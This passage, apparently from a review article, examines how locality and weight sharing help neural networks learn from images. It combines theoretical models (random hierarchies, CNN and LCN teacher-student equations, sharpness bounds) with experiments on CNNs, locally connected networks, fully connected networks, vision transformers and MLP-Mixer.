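*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more restricted kind of hierarchy, the random hierarchy model, which generates each input from its label. Each class has $m$ alternative descriptions, each a sequence of $s$ high-level features. Each of those features has $m$ alternative descriptions, each a sequence of $s$ lower-level features, and so on for $L$ levels, which gives an input of $s^L$ symbols. The descriptions are random, except that no two features share one. The $m$ descriptions of the same feature are synonyms, because exchanging them never changes the label.

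With $n_c$ classes, deep CNNs learned the task from about

$$n_c\, m^L$$

examples. For eight classes, eight synonyms, pairs of features and three levels, this is 4,096 examples, out of 16.8 million possible inputs. FCNs with one hidden layer needed a substantial share of all possible inputs.

The networks can find synonyms because synonymous patches have the same correlations with the label. The number $n_c m^L$ is also the number of examples at which these correlations stand out from random fluctuations. With the correlations removed, even a CNN with exactly the right wiring needed to train on almost every possible input. Deep networks in the lazy regime failed too.

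Deep FCNs did about as well as deep CNNs, so networks don't need built-in locality to avoid exponential growth in this model. Depth and the ability to learn new features matter more. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and Lee, 2026) proves that a deep CNN can learn the model efficiently if it is trained one layer at a time.

Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, changed the task to predicting the last symbol of a sequence from all the others. They compared a CNN, an LCN and a transformer, a network built from layers of full self-attention. All three learned the hierarchy in stages, starting with the symbols nearest the end. Leaving out a common factor, reaching stage $\ell$ takes

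- $m^{2\ell+1}$ examples for the transformer, and
- $m^{\ell+2}$ examples for the CNN.

With $m = 4$, the transformer and the CNN need the same number of training examples at the first stage, but at the third the transformer needs 16,384 and the CNN needs 1,024. The CNN's loss approaches its limit with an exponent twice as large as the transformer's.

The difference comes from reusing what the network has learned. Synonyms are easiest to recognize near the end of the sequence, where they correlate most strongly with the last symbol. A CNN applies the same weights to the rest of the sequence, and can then work with the recognized features instead of the raw symbols. The transformer did not gain this advantage, although it also uses the same weights at every position. It adds a learned code for each position to the input, so it can treat the same symbols differently depending on their position.

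The LCN's error curve matched the CNN's for two stages and then fell more slowly. From there it had the same shape as the transformer's, apart from a constant factor in the number of examples. Weight sharing therefore changed the exponent in the later stages and local wiring alone did not, the reverse of Favero and colleagues' result. In their model, weight sharing reduces the number of examples needed by a factor equal to the number of patches, however much data there is. In the hierarchy, it reduces that number by a factor of $m$ for every stage after the first. More data let the network reach more stages, so the reduction grows with the data and changes the exponent.

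### Exact equations for CNN and LCN students

*The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) calculates the whole course of training for students that learn their features. Each input has $P$ positions, and each position holds $D$ random numbers, like the channels in the later layers of a CNN. The teacher has a single filter that reads $k_t$ neighbouring positions. It applies the filter everywhere, passes each result through a smooth nonlinear function, and adds up the values. The student is a CNN or an LCN with filter size $k_s \ge k_t$. It uses each example for only one step of gradient descent.

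When $D$ is large, the random details average out, so a few numbers, such as how well the student's weights line up with the teacher's, are enough to describe training. Mori and Weber derive exact differential equations for these numbers, and simulations with $D = 1{,}000$ already match the equations.

If the positions are uncorrelated, the LCN follows exactly the same error curve as the CNN but takes $P$ times as many examples. Each example gives the CNN's shared filter $P$ corrections, one from every position, but gives each LCN filter only the correction from its own position. Favero and colleagues found the same factor for kernels, but here it holds throughout training and at both large and small learning rates.

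A CNN with the right filter size learns the teacher from a number of examples proportional to $D$. If the filter is too large, the number is proportional to $D \log D$. The extra factor comes from having several equally good solutions. A filter of three positions can reproduce a one-position teacher by using its first, middle or last position and setting the other weights to zero. In this case the student starts out with almost equal overlap with all three. It then gets stuck on a plateau where it favours neither end, and leaves only because random starting weights are never perfectly balanced. The initial imbalance is about $D^{-1/2}$ and grows exponentially, as $e^{\kappa\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the number of examples divided by $D$. It reaches order 1 when

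$$D^{-1/2} e^{\kappa\tau} \approx 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tau \approx \frac{\ln D}{2\kappa}.$$

Increasing the number of features from a thousand to a trillion only quadruples its logarithm. Mori and Weber found this scaling by solving their equations numerically for CNN students and have not proved it.

#### When positions are correlated

Correlations between positions can reverse the ranking of the two students. Mori and Weber mostly study the case where every pair of positions has the same correlation $c$. At the same learning rate, the LCN then has the lower error both early and late in training. If the labels contain random noise, the error eventually stops falling, because each step also fits some of the noise. For a teacher of standard size and a small learning rate, the remaining errors are proportional to

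$$\text{LCN: } \frac{P}{\sqrt{3}}, \qquad \text{CNN: } \frac{P}{\sqrt{3}} + \frac{P(P-1)\,c}{\sqrt{4-c^2}}.$$

With six positions and $c = 0.5$, the CNN's error is about 3.2 times the LCN's. An error in the CNN's shared filter affects every position, and when the positions are correlated, these effects tend to have the same sign and add up. The LCN's filters have separate errors, which partly cancel.

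But the CNN student does best with a lower learning rate than the LCN student, and the remaining error is proportional to the learning rate. When Mori and Weber chose the best constant rate for each student and each length of training, the LCN had the lower error only after short training with strong correlations, and the CNN had the lower error after long training. Comparing the two at a single learning rate could therefore give the wrong ranking.

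The correlation between pixels in a photograph falls with distance, but in Mori and Weber's calculations neighbouring positions are no more correlated than distant ones. Their general equations allow for correlations that fall with distance, but Mori and Weber leave that case for future work. Their inputs are Gaussian and contain no objects or edges. Each example is used only once, so the results don't cover repeated training on a limited dataset.

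### Step size and the geometry of patches

In all these models, a teacher or a set of rules generates the labels. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (Liang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the fact that the step size limits which solutions gradient descent can reach, and makes no assumption about how the labels depend on the inputs.

Suppose the loss depends on one weight $w$ as $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature. A gradient descent step of size $\eta$ changes $w$ to $(1 - \eta\lambda)w$. This brings $w$ closer to the minimum only if $\lambda$ is below $2/\eta$. If the curvature is greater, each step overshoots by more than the last. In a network with many weights, the largest curvature in any direction, called the sharpness, plays the role of $\lambda$. During training, the sharpness typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and then hovers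 there, which is called the edge of stability.

Liang and colleagues prove that a limit on sharpness restricts how strongly each unit can affect the output. The restriction is weaker for units that respond to fewer training patches. A network can therefore memorize its training labels while staying within the limit if the patches allow each example to have a unit that responds to almost nothing else.

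Their networks have one hidden layer with shared weights. Each unit reads groups of $m$ out of $d$ inputs and averages its responses over the groups. The first theorem covers inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions. With a high probability, the difference between the error on the training examples and on new ones is at most of order

$$n^{-1/6}$$

when $m$ is small compared with $d$. The rate is slow, since reducing the bound to a tenth takes a million times as many examples, and the bound also contains a constant that depends on $d$. But earlier work found that for FCNs on the same data, the limit on sharpness gives no useful guarantee at all. A sparse network does better because the squares of all $d$ inputs add up to 1, so the squares of any $m$ of them usually add up to only about $m/d$. Most patches therefore lie crowded together near zero, where a unit can hardly respond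 to one without responding to many others.

The second theorem shows by counterexample that small patches don't prevent memorization by themselves. Suppose no patch has a norm above 1, and every training example with a non-zero label contains a patch of norm exactly 1 that occurs nowhere else. That patch lies on the unit sphere, so a hyperplane can separate it from all the other patches. A sparse network with one unit per example can then fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. If the labels are between −1 and 1, the network's sharpness is at most $1 + 3/n$, while a step size of 0.2 allows a sharpness of up to 10.

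#### Sparse wiring and local wiring

The theorem about spherical data gives the same guarantee for random groups of $m$ inputs as for adjacent ones, because a uniform distribution over a sphere does not change when the inputs are reordered. The theorem therefore supports sparse connectivity but gives no reason to prefer neighbouring inputs.

A small example in the same work shows when the choice of inputs does matter. Three random numbers that form a point on a sphere are spaced out with zeros to make nine inputs:

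$$(z_1, 0, 0,\; z_2, 0, 0,\; z_3, 0, 0).$$

Suppose each unit reads three inputs at a time. If it reads adjacent inputs, every patch has the form $(z, 0, 0)$ and varies in only one direction. If it reads every third input, one of the patches is $(z_1, z_2, z_3)$, the full point on the sphere, and memorization becomes easy. Both networks are equally sparse. Local wiring is better here only because of where the zeros are, and moving them could reverse the result.

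The case for adjacency therefore depends on measurements of real images. Liang and colleagues sampled ten million 3 by 3 patches from CIFAR-10. Each patch has 27 values, but 3 of the 27 directions accounted for 90% of the variance. Whole images needed more than 100 of their 3,072 directions to reach the same share. It was also harder to separate one patch from the others with a hyperplane than to do the same for a whole image. Correlations between neighbouring pixels are a likely reason. If nine pixels are nearly alike, their overall brightness and a gradual change across the patch account for most of the variation.

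This comparison changes two things at once, because a 3 by 3 patch is both smaller than an image and made of neighbouring pixels. Comparing such patches with sets of nine pixels from random places would test adjacency more fairly. Distant pixels are less correlated, so the variance of the scattered sets would probably be spread over more directions and restrict memorization less. The published figures do not include this comparison, so they do not show how much adjacency adds to sparseness.

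Liang and colleagues also trained a network with 3 by 3 patches and an equally wide FCN on CIFAR-10 images with noisy labels. Both reached the edge of stability. Only the FCN fitted the noise, and the local network's final error was much lower. The local network also shared its weights and averaged over positions, so the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from local wiring. The theory requires neither feature, and Liang and colleagues prove a similar restriction for networks with separate weights.

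### Why the models disagree about the size of the benefit

Depending on the model, reading more inputs than necessary lowers the exponent of the error curve, multiplies the number of examples needed by a power of the input size, or adds only a logarithm. These results are compatible because each model keeps different quantities fixed.

| Model | What stays fixed | What grows | Cost of reading too many inputs | Cost of separate weights |
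|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favero and colleagues | Input size, filter sizes | Number of examples | Lower exponent | Factor equal to the number of patches |
| Lahoti and colleagues | Target error | Number and size of patches | Polynomial factor | Polynomial factor |
| Random hierarchy, last symbol | Synonyms per feature | Stages learned | Constant factor in later stages | Lower exponent |
| Mori and Weber | Number of positions, filter sizes | Features per position | Factor of $\log D$ | Factor $P$ if positions are uncorrelated |

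The models differ most in how much of the target's form is built into the student. In Favero and colleagues' kernel model, the teacher can be any function of a given smoothness, so the examples have to cover the whole space of possible patches, and halving the distance between them takes $2^s$ times as many. In Mori and Weber's model, the student already has the right form, and training only has to find the weights. Enlarging a filter from 3 to 27 positions gives it nine times as many weights to learn, whereas the same enlargement in Favero and colleagues' model divides the exponent by nine. Mori and Weber also keep the filter sizes fixed while $D$ grows, so a factor of nine does not change how the number of examples scales with $D$, and only the logarithm from the plateau remains. Lahoti and colleagues also use a target of known form, but they let the number of patches grow, so the number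 of unknown weights grows with it and the factor becomes polynomial.

Trained image networks probably fall in between, since they learn features but aren't given the form of the target. One piece of evidence, discussed by Liang and colleagues, is a test of filter sizes in ConvNeXt, a 2022 CNN. Enlarging the filters from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 improved ImageNet accuracy, but going to 11 by 11 made little difference. The second increase more than doubles the number of positions each filter covers. In the kernel model, that would cut the exponent by more than half if the smaller filter was already large enough. The small effect in practice is closer to Mori and Weber's result, although a single test on a large training set is weak evidence of how the error changes with the number of examples.

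Error curves measured over a wide range of training set sizes could distinguish the two accounts. If locality changes the exponent, the curves of a local network and an FCN should move apart on logarithmic axes as the training set grows. If locality only reduces the data needed by a constant factor, the curves should stay parallel.

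## Experiments that remove locality from image classifiers

Theorists choose the rule that produces the labels in the solvable models, but nobody knows the rule that connects photographs to their labels. Researchers have therefore tested the value of locality on photographs by removing it from the network, or by breaking up the neighbourhoods in the images, and then retraining.

Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, or ImageNet, which has 1.28 million larger ones in 1,000 classes. Many are from 2018 to 2021, and their scores are now outdated. Some of the networks were weak even at the time, and current image models label nearly every CIFAR-10 test image correctly. The scores are therefore useful for comparing networks within the same experiment.

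### Local wiring with separate weights

If an LCN is less accurate than a CNN with the same connections, the difference is due to weight sharing and not to locality.

Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, made this comparison because neurons in the brain have local connections but no known way of sharing weights. With standard training on ImageNet, the CNN correctly classified 36.1% of test images and the LCN 28.6%. For CIFAR-10, they describe the gap as "not large" and suggest that good performance does not require weight sharing. But they had chosen the architecture to suit a different learning rule and removed channels because a full-sized LCN would have needed too many computational resources. Both ImageNet scores were low even for 2018.

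Pogodin, Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks*, found a larger gap between the CNN and the LCN with a stronger network. They used a half-width ResNet-18, a CNN with shortcuts that carry values past some of its layers. The CNN reached 63.5% on ImageNet and the LCN 46.7%, in one training run each. Sharing weights in the first layer alone raised the LCN's score to 52.2%.

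Weight sharing can also work when it is approximate and intermittent. In another version, Pogodin and colleagues periodically paused training and replaced the LCN's weights with averages over units three positions apart. Averaging after every batch of 256 images gave 61.7%, nearly the CNN's score, and averaging after every 100 batches gave 54.5%.

An LCN can also learn part of what weight sharing builds in, if the training data include augmentation (altered copies of the images), such as random shifts. Pogodin and colleagues measured this effect with a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10:

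| Training images | CNN | LCN |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 84.1% | 67.2% |
| Random shifts of up to 4 pixels | 88.3% | 80.9% |
| The same shifts, 16 versions of each image per batch | – | 85.0% |

Random shifts cut the gap from 17 points to 7. Including sixteen shifted versions of each image in a batch brought the LCN within about 3 points of the CNN trained on single shifted images, but took much more computation. Allowing shifts of up to 8 pixels did not narrow the gap further. These results support the explanation suggested earlier for the LCN's success in Poggio and colleagues' experiment.

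Elsayed, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Spatial Invariance with Low-Rank Local Connectivity*, used no data augmentation. Their CNN, with three layers of 64 channels, scored 78.8% on CIFAR-10. Giving just one layer separate weights at each position reduced accuracy to 62.5% for the first layer, 69.3% for the second and 71.9% for the third. These losses may be somewhat exaggerated, because they trained every network with the same learning rate. When Pogodin and colleagues tuned the rates separately, the LCN's rate was a tenth of the CNN's or less.

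The result was different for CelebA, a collection of portraits. Like the cropped passport photographs in the earlier example, they are roughly aligned, so eyes and mouths fall in similar places. The task was to classify the person's gender, and separate weights in the third layer raised accuracy from 96.7% to 97.3%. Much of the gain came from information about position alone, since a CNN with an extra learned constant for each row and column reached 97.1%.

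Elsayed and colleagues also built layers between full sharing and no sharing, in which the filter at each position is a mixture of a few shared filters. Using such a layer as the third layer raised the CIFAR-10 score to 82.7%, higher than either extreme. But the mixture has more weights than an ordinary convolution, and a CNN widened to the same number of weights reached 82.4%. On ImageNet, the widened CNN matched the mixtures in one test and beat them in another, by 78.5% to 77.8%. Extra weights can therefore provide a similar gain without relaxed sharing.

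### One shuffle for every image

Shuffling the pixels changes the data instead of the network. The experimenter picks one random rearrangement of the pixel positions, applies it to every training and test image, and trains the network from scratch. In theory, this should hurt a convolutional network but not a fully connected one.

Ivan (2019) ran this test without augmentation in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*. The CNN followed VGG16, a deep design from 2014, and the FCN consisted of the CNN's final layers.

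| Dataset | CNN, original | CNN, shuffled | FCN, original | FCN, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

On all three datasets, the CNN was better than the FCN on the original images and slightly worse on the shuffled ones. Shuffling lowered the CNN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nearly 32 points. Its architecture did not change, so its depth and small number of weights cannot by themselves explain its lead on ordinary photographs, which also depends on how the pixels are arranged. MNIST reveals less about locality because its digits are centred and similar enough for an FCN to classify almost all of them, so a CNN can improve on it only slightly.

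The CNN's 57.3% accuracy on shuffled photographs is far above the 10% expected from guessing. The shuffle preserves the differences between classes, and the CNN's final layers are fully connected, so they can still combine information from the whole image. Its mistakes were also similar, and it still confused cats and dogs most often.

Milder shuffles also lowered accuracy. Ivan cut each image into a 4 by 4 grid of blocks and rearranged the blocks, leaving the 8 by 8 pixels inside each one in order. Accuracy fell considerably, so the CNN had relied on more than the contents of separate blocks. Ivan also tried swapping pixels only within a limited distance, and accuracy dropped quickly as that distance grew.

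Shuffling does not isolate the effect of locality, however, because it also destroys the repeated patterns that weight sharing exploits. In the original photographs, an edge looks much the same in the top left corner as in the bottom right. After shuffling, the two edges become different scatterings of pixels, and no single filter can detect both. An LCN does not share weights, so it could lose only the benefit of its local wiring, but Ivan did not train one on shuffled images.

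Ivan recovered some of the lost accuracy by replacing all the convolutional layers with two whose filters read every fourth pixel. This network reached 62% on shuffled CIFAR-10. Ivan attributes the improvement to wider filters capturing long-range correlations. But after a random shuffle, pixels four places apart are no more related than adjacent ones, so the improvement may instead come from having fewer convolutional layers.

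### Converting a CNN into an FCN

Since an FCN can copy any CNN exactly, one can train a network under the CNN's restrictions and lift them partway through. d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019) did this in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions* to find out when in training the restrictions matter.

Their CNN had three convolutional layers of 64 channels. It reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training without augmentation for 150 epochs (passes through the training set). An FCN of the equivalent size, starting from random weights, reached only 55% to 57.5%. They saved the CNN's weights at various points in training and copied each set into an FCN, setting all connections outside the patches to zero. They then trained each FCN for another 100 epochs, letting every weight change.

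- Conversion before any training gave about 62.5%. This network never trained under the restrictions and only started from weights that satisfied them.
- Conversion after about 20 epochs gave a slightly higher accuracy than the CNN ever reached.
- Conversion near the end left the accuracy at the CNN's level.

Starting from a CNN's untrained weights thus added at least five points, about a third of the gap between the FCN and the CNN. This does not contradict the theorems on sample size, because their symmetry argument requires starting weights that look the same after any rotation of the inputs, and weights that are zero outside small patches don't meet that condition. The other two results suggest that the restrictions help mainly early in training, by steering the network towards a good solution that gradient descent on an FCN would miss.

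The converted networks also stayed close to local wiring. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that the overall size of the weights outside the patches never exceeded 8% of the overall size of all the weights, compared with about 97% in the ordinary FCN. The few long-range weights that developed in the first layer traced faint silhouettes of objects. They were useless alone but improved accuracy in combination with the local filters.

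The advantage over the CNN is less certain than the advantage over the FCN. The learning rate dropped to a tenth of its value at conversion, while the CNN kept its original rate throughout, and a lower rate late in training often improves accuracy by itself. The pattern was similar with Adam and with a larger CNN on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Conversion removes the locality and weight-sharing constraints together, so the experiment cannot show which of them is needed at the start.

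### Learning which pixels are neighbours

Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, asked whether an FCN could discover local wiring if training merely encouraged it to have few connections. The method, β-LASSO, adds a penalty on the absolute size of each weight $w$, so that every step of training becomes

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\big(g + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(w)\big),$$

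where $g$ is the gradient, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The second term moves every weight towards zero by the same amount. After each step, the method sets any weight smaller than $\beta\lambda$ to exactly zero. A connection survives only if the data keep pushing its weight away from zero.

The penalty treats all pairs of pixels alike, but the surviving connections of each first-layer unit clustered in a small neighbourhood. The unit had no connection to many of the pixels in that neighbourhood, probably because adjacent pixels are so similar that using all of them adds little. CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 78.6% to 85.2%, close to the 85.9% of the corresponding LCN. With ordinary training, the same FCN learned dense filters, but neighbouring weights tended to have similar values.

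The theorems left open whether an FCN can use the correlations between neighbouring pixels to make up for its lack of built-in locality. With β-LASSO, it largely can. The lower bound of $d^2$ examples does not apply to this method, because rotating the inputs changes a penalty on absolute values but not the usual penalty on squares.

Weight sharing may be learnable as well. Neyshabur expected a penalty that pulls weights towards equal values to help little unless the pattern of sharing was simple. *Weight-Sharing Regularization* (2023) applied such a penalty to a three-layer FCN and reported higher CIFAR-10 accuracy than with β-LASSO. The network learned local filters that repeated across the image.

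Both experiments relied on heavy augmentation, which gave the FCNs information about the grid, because making a shifted or rotated copy of an image requires knowing where each pixel belongs. Neyshabur lists an earlier FCN that reached only 58.1% without augmentation. Someone whose images had been scrambled in an unknown order could not make these copies, and the method might work much less well.

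### Transformers on single pixels

A vision transformer usually cuts an image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each square into one token, using the same weights for every square. Its attention layers can connect any two tokens, but this first step is local because each token combines pixels from only one square.

In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) made every pixel a token instead of grouping neighbouring pixels into patches. The network learns a code for each position, starting from random values, so nothing in the architecture indicates which pixels are neighbours, although the same weights are still applied to every pixel. They report strong results in classification, in filling in hidden parts of images and in image generation, and they question whether vision architectures need locality.

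Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Scaling Laws in Patchification* that such networks work at full image size. They shrank the squares step by step, and accuracy kept improving down to a single pixel, at which point an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 50,176 tokens instead of 196. With single-pixel tokens, a base-sized model reached 84.6% accuracy on ImageNet, far above any of the LCN and CNN scores from the experiments with separate weights.

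Smaller squares produce more tokens and require far more computation per image, so the improvement is not evidence that locality was harmful. With full attention, going from squares 16 pixels wide to single pixels multiplies the number of token pairs by 65,536. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to information that larger squares lose through compression.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about what shrinking the squares removes. Nguyen and colleagues see it as removing the last local operation. Liang and colleagues point out that it also reduces the number of inputs the first layer combines at once, which in their theory should strengthen the protection against memorizing the training data. On this reading, the trend supports sparse connectivity even though the later layers are not local.

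*ConViT* (d'Ascoli et al., 2021) took the opposite approach and started with a transformer that had locality built in. In most of its layers, attention initially works like a convolution, with each head attending to a fixed displacement from the current token. A learned gate in each head sets the balance between position and content, so training can move the network away from local attention. After training, some heads in the early layers still relied on position, while later layers relied mostly on content.

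With the full ImageNet training set, ConViT scored about 81%, compared with 80% for a similar transformer that did not start with local attention. With a tenth of the images, the scores were about 60% and 48%. The conventional account predicts this larger benefit with less data. ConViT also had more weights, about 27 million compared with 22 million, but the extra weights are unlikely to explain a lead that grew when there was less data to train them.

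### Labels from small patches

All these experiments change how a network learns. An experiment can instead limit the information available to the network, which tests the second premise of the conventional account, that the targets are mostly local.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, altered the CNN ResNet-50 so that each of its units depended on only a small square of the image. Their network, BagNet, computes scores for all 1,000 classes from each square separately and then averages them, so the arrangement of the squares does not affect its answer.

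With squares of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the image's area, the correct class was among BagNet's five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of test images, compared with about 93% for an unrestricted ResNet-50. Squares of 17 by 17 pixels were enough to match AlexNet, the CNN that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Adding up separate contributions from small patches is therefore enough to find the label of most ImageNet photographs, or at least to narrow it down to five, which is direct evidence for the second premise.

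A network can do well on ImageNet using only small patches, without recognizing the overall shape of anything. These patches mostly show textures such as fur, feathers or brickwork. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) tested CNNs on images with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with the skin of an elephant. The CNNs mostly named the texture, whereas people mostly named the shape. When trained on images with misleading textures, the same architecture relied mostly on shape. Local wiring therefore does not force a deep CNN to depend on texture. CNNs trained on ImageNet do so because texture helps predict the labels, and a task that required shape would be less local.

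### Dividing the gap between FCN and CNN

Neyshabur made the most complete comparison, between an FCN, an LCN and a CNN built to the same plan. The deep version has eight convolutional layers and the shallow version has one, both followed by two fully connected layers. Neyshabur trained all the networks with heavy augmentation and chose settings such as the strength of the weight penalty separately for each. The accuracies below are for 4,000 epochs. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers. The last column is the LCN's lead over the FCN divided by the CNN's lead over the FCN.

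| Dataset and depth | FCN | LCN | CNN | Share due to local wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deep | 63.6% | 86.1% | 89.8% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, shallow | 78.6% | 85.9% | 87.1% | 86% |
| CIFAR-100, deep | 35.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% | 76% |
| CIFAR-100, shallow | 51.4% | 62.0% | 62.5% | 96% |
| SVHN, deep | 91.0% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 100% |
| SVHN, shallow | 91.8% | 94.0% | 93.4% | All (LCN ahead of CNN) |

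Neyshabur concludes that the main benefit of convolution comes from local connectivity. The figures support this for heavily augmented training, but the shares may be misleading for three reasons.

The deep FCN is an unusually poor baseline. It has 256 million weights, compared with 3.4 million in the deep LCN, and does much worse than the shallow FCN. If the shallow FCN's 78.6% is the baseline instead, local wiring accounts for two thirds of the deep CNN's lead on CIFAR-10 rather than 86%. The shallow networks are a fairer comparison, since even the shallow CNN has 138 million weights.

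Augmentation also favours the LCN. No single study compares all three networks on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but combining Ivan's FCN (59.3%) with Pogodin and colleagues' LCN (67.2%) and CNN (84.1%) gives a rough estimate. In this estimate, local wiring accounts for about 8 of the 25 points between the FCN and the CNN, and weight sharing accounts for the rest. The architectures differ, so the exact share means little, but weight sharing matters more than local wiring here, the reverse of the order with augmentation. Weight sharing also mattered more in Le Cun's 1989 experiment with digits.

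Replacing an FCN with an LCN makes the connections sparse as well as local. None of these comparisons includes a network with equally few connections to randomly chosen pixels, which would separate the two effects. β-LASSO comes closest, since it encourages sparsity but not locality. It recovered 78% of the shallow CNN's lead on CIFAR-10, but the connections it kept were mostly local, which suggests that sparsity helps most when the inputs are neighbours.

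These experiments provide no FCN score for ImageNet, so they can show only the contribution of weight sharing. It was 7.5 points in Bartunov and colleagues' small network and 16.8 in Pogodin and colleagues' larger one. Pogodin and colleagues trained with random crops and mirror images, so even with standard augmentation, the LCN remained far behind the CNN on this harder task.

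## Image models without built-in locality: what more data changes and what they learn

Most of the experiments above compare networks on a training set of fixed size, so they cannot show whether networks without built-in locality catch up as the training set grows. Google researchers began testing this on a large scale in 2020, with up to 300 million photographs.

### Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer

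Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* and compared it with ResNets. They pre-trained each network on a large collection of labelled photographs, then trained it more briefly on the test task. The collections were ImageNet (1.3 million images), ImageNet-21k (14 million) and JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 303 million.

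A vision transformer still has some built-in locality, because each token combines the pixels of one 16 by 16 square. The squares' position codes start out random, so the network has to learn which squares are neighbours.

After pre-training on ImageNet alone, the transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of comparable size, and a large transformer did worse than a smaller one (76.5% against 77.9%). After pre-training on JFT-300M, the large one did better (87.1% against 84.2%). When Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained on random subsets of JFT-300M, a small transformer was much worse than a ResNet-50 of similar speed with 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more. They concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". Putting a ResNet in front of the transformer helped slightly when the models were trained with little compute, but the benefit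 vanished for larger models.

*MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) removed attention as well. Mixer alternates between two kinds of fully connected layers. One processes each square separately with the same weights, and the other combines values from all the squares. The table gives ImageNet accuracies from the paper's comparison. BiT is a large ResNet adapted for pre-training, and NFNet is a newer CNN.

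| Pre-training images | Mixer | Vision transformer | BiT | NFNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 76.4% | 79.7% | – | 86.5% |
| 14 million | 84.2% | 85.3% | 85.4% | – |
| 300 million | 87.9% | 88.6% | 87.5% | 89.2% |

Mixer and the transformer both overtake BiT between 14 million and 300 million images, which is consistent with the conventional account. But neither overtakes NFNet, which also took less computing time than the transformer to pre-train on the largest collection. The crossover therefore depends partly on the choice of CNN. Model sizes and image resolutions also vary across the table, so small differences mean little.

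Tolstikhin and colleagues trained Mixer and a ResNet-50 on JFT-300M images after rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way. Changing the order of the squares and scrambling the pixels inside every square identically made no difference to Mixer but badly hurt the ResNet's accuracy. Scrambling pixels across the whole image lowered Mixer's accuracy by about 45% and the ResNet's by about 75%. So Mixer doesn't depend on the order of the squares, but it does benefit from having neighbouring pixels in the same square. As in Ivan's shuffling experiments, though, some of the drop in accuracy may come from weight sharing.

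### Fully connected networks on 12 million images

Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, used fully connected networks (FCNs), with neither patches nor weight sharing. They shrank larger images to 64 by 64 pixels and trained with heavy augmentation. Without pre-training, their best FCN reached 75.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 31.7% on ImageNet, compared with 93.2% and 69.7% for a ResNet-18.

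Pre-training a larger FCN on about 12 million images from ImageNet-21k raised the CIFAR-10 score to 94.2%, slightly above the score of the ResNet-18 without pre-training. On ImageNet the FCN reached only 43.3%, or 51.5% when it averaged its predictions over 100 random crops of each test image. The benefit from cropping suggests that the FCN was less accurate on off-centre objects, a problem that weight sharing addresses more directly than locality does.

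More images could not replace augmentation. A smaller FCN scored 91.5% on CIFAR-10 after augmented pre-training, but only 69.9% after pre-training on the same 12 million images unaltered. This was lower than the 75.4% scored by the FCN trained only on augmented CIFAR-10 images. Random crops and mirror images give the network information about which changes do not change the label and, as in the β-LASSO experiments, about the pixel grid.

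Bachmann and colleagues also measured how best to divide a computing budget $C$ between the number of weights $P$ and the number of training images $N$:

$$P \propto C^{0.35}, \qquad N \propto C^{0.65}.$$

With 100 times the computation, a fully connected network should have about 5 times as many weights and train on about 20 times as many images. For transformers trained on text, earlier work recommends about 10 times as many weights and 10 times as much text. Bachmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the fully connected network's weaker inductive bias, which more examples have to make up for.

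Their results are also evidence on whether locality changes the exponent of the error curve or only a constant factor. When the number of pre-training images limited performance, the FCN's error on CIFAR-100 fell with an exponent of about 0.35. In Favero and colleagues' kernel model, an FCN that reads 12,288 values would have an exponent close to zero. The measured exponent is instead within the range of 0.3 to 0.5 that they cite for good networks on ImageNet, which favours the view that locality changes only a constant factor. However, the comparison is loose because the tasks differ and augmentation gave the FCN information about the grid.

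The FCNs also needed little computation to run. One with 67 million weights needs about 67 million operations per image, while a ResNet-152 with 60 million weights needs 13 billion, because a CNN uses each weight at many positions. Local wiring saves computation when the networks being compared have the same number of units, as in the worked example at the start, but not when they have the same number of weights.

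### CNNs trained on the same scale

In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) argue that many papers compared vision transformers with weak CNNs, and that the strongest transformers were also trained with far more computation. They pre-trained NFNets, a family of CNNs from 2021, on about 4 billion labelled images from the JFT-4B dataset without changing the architecture.

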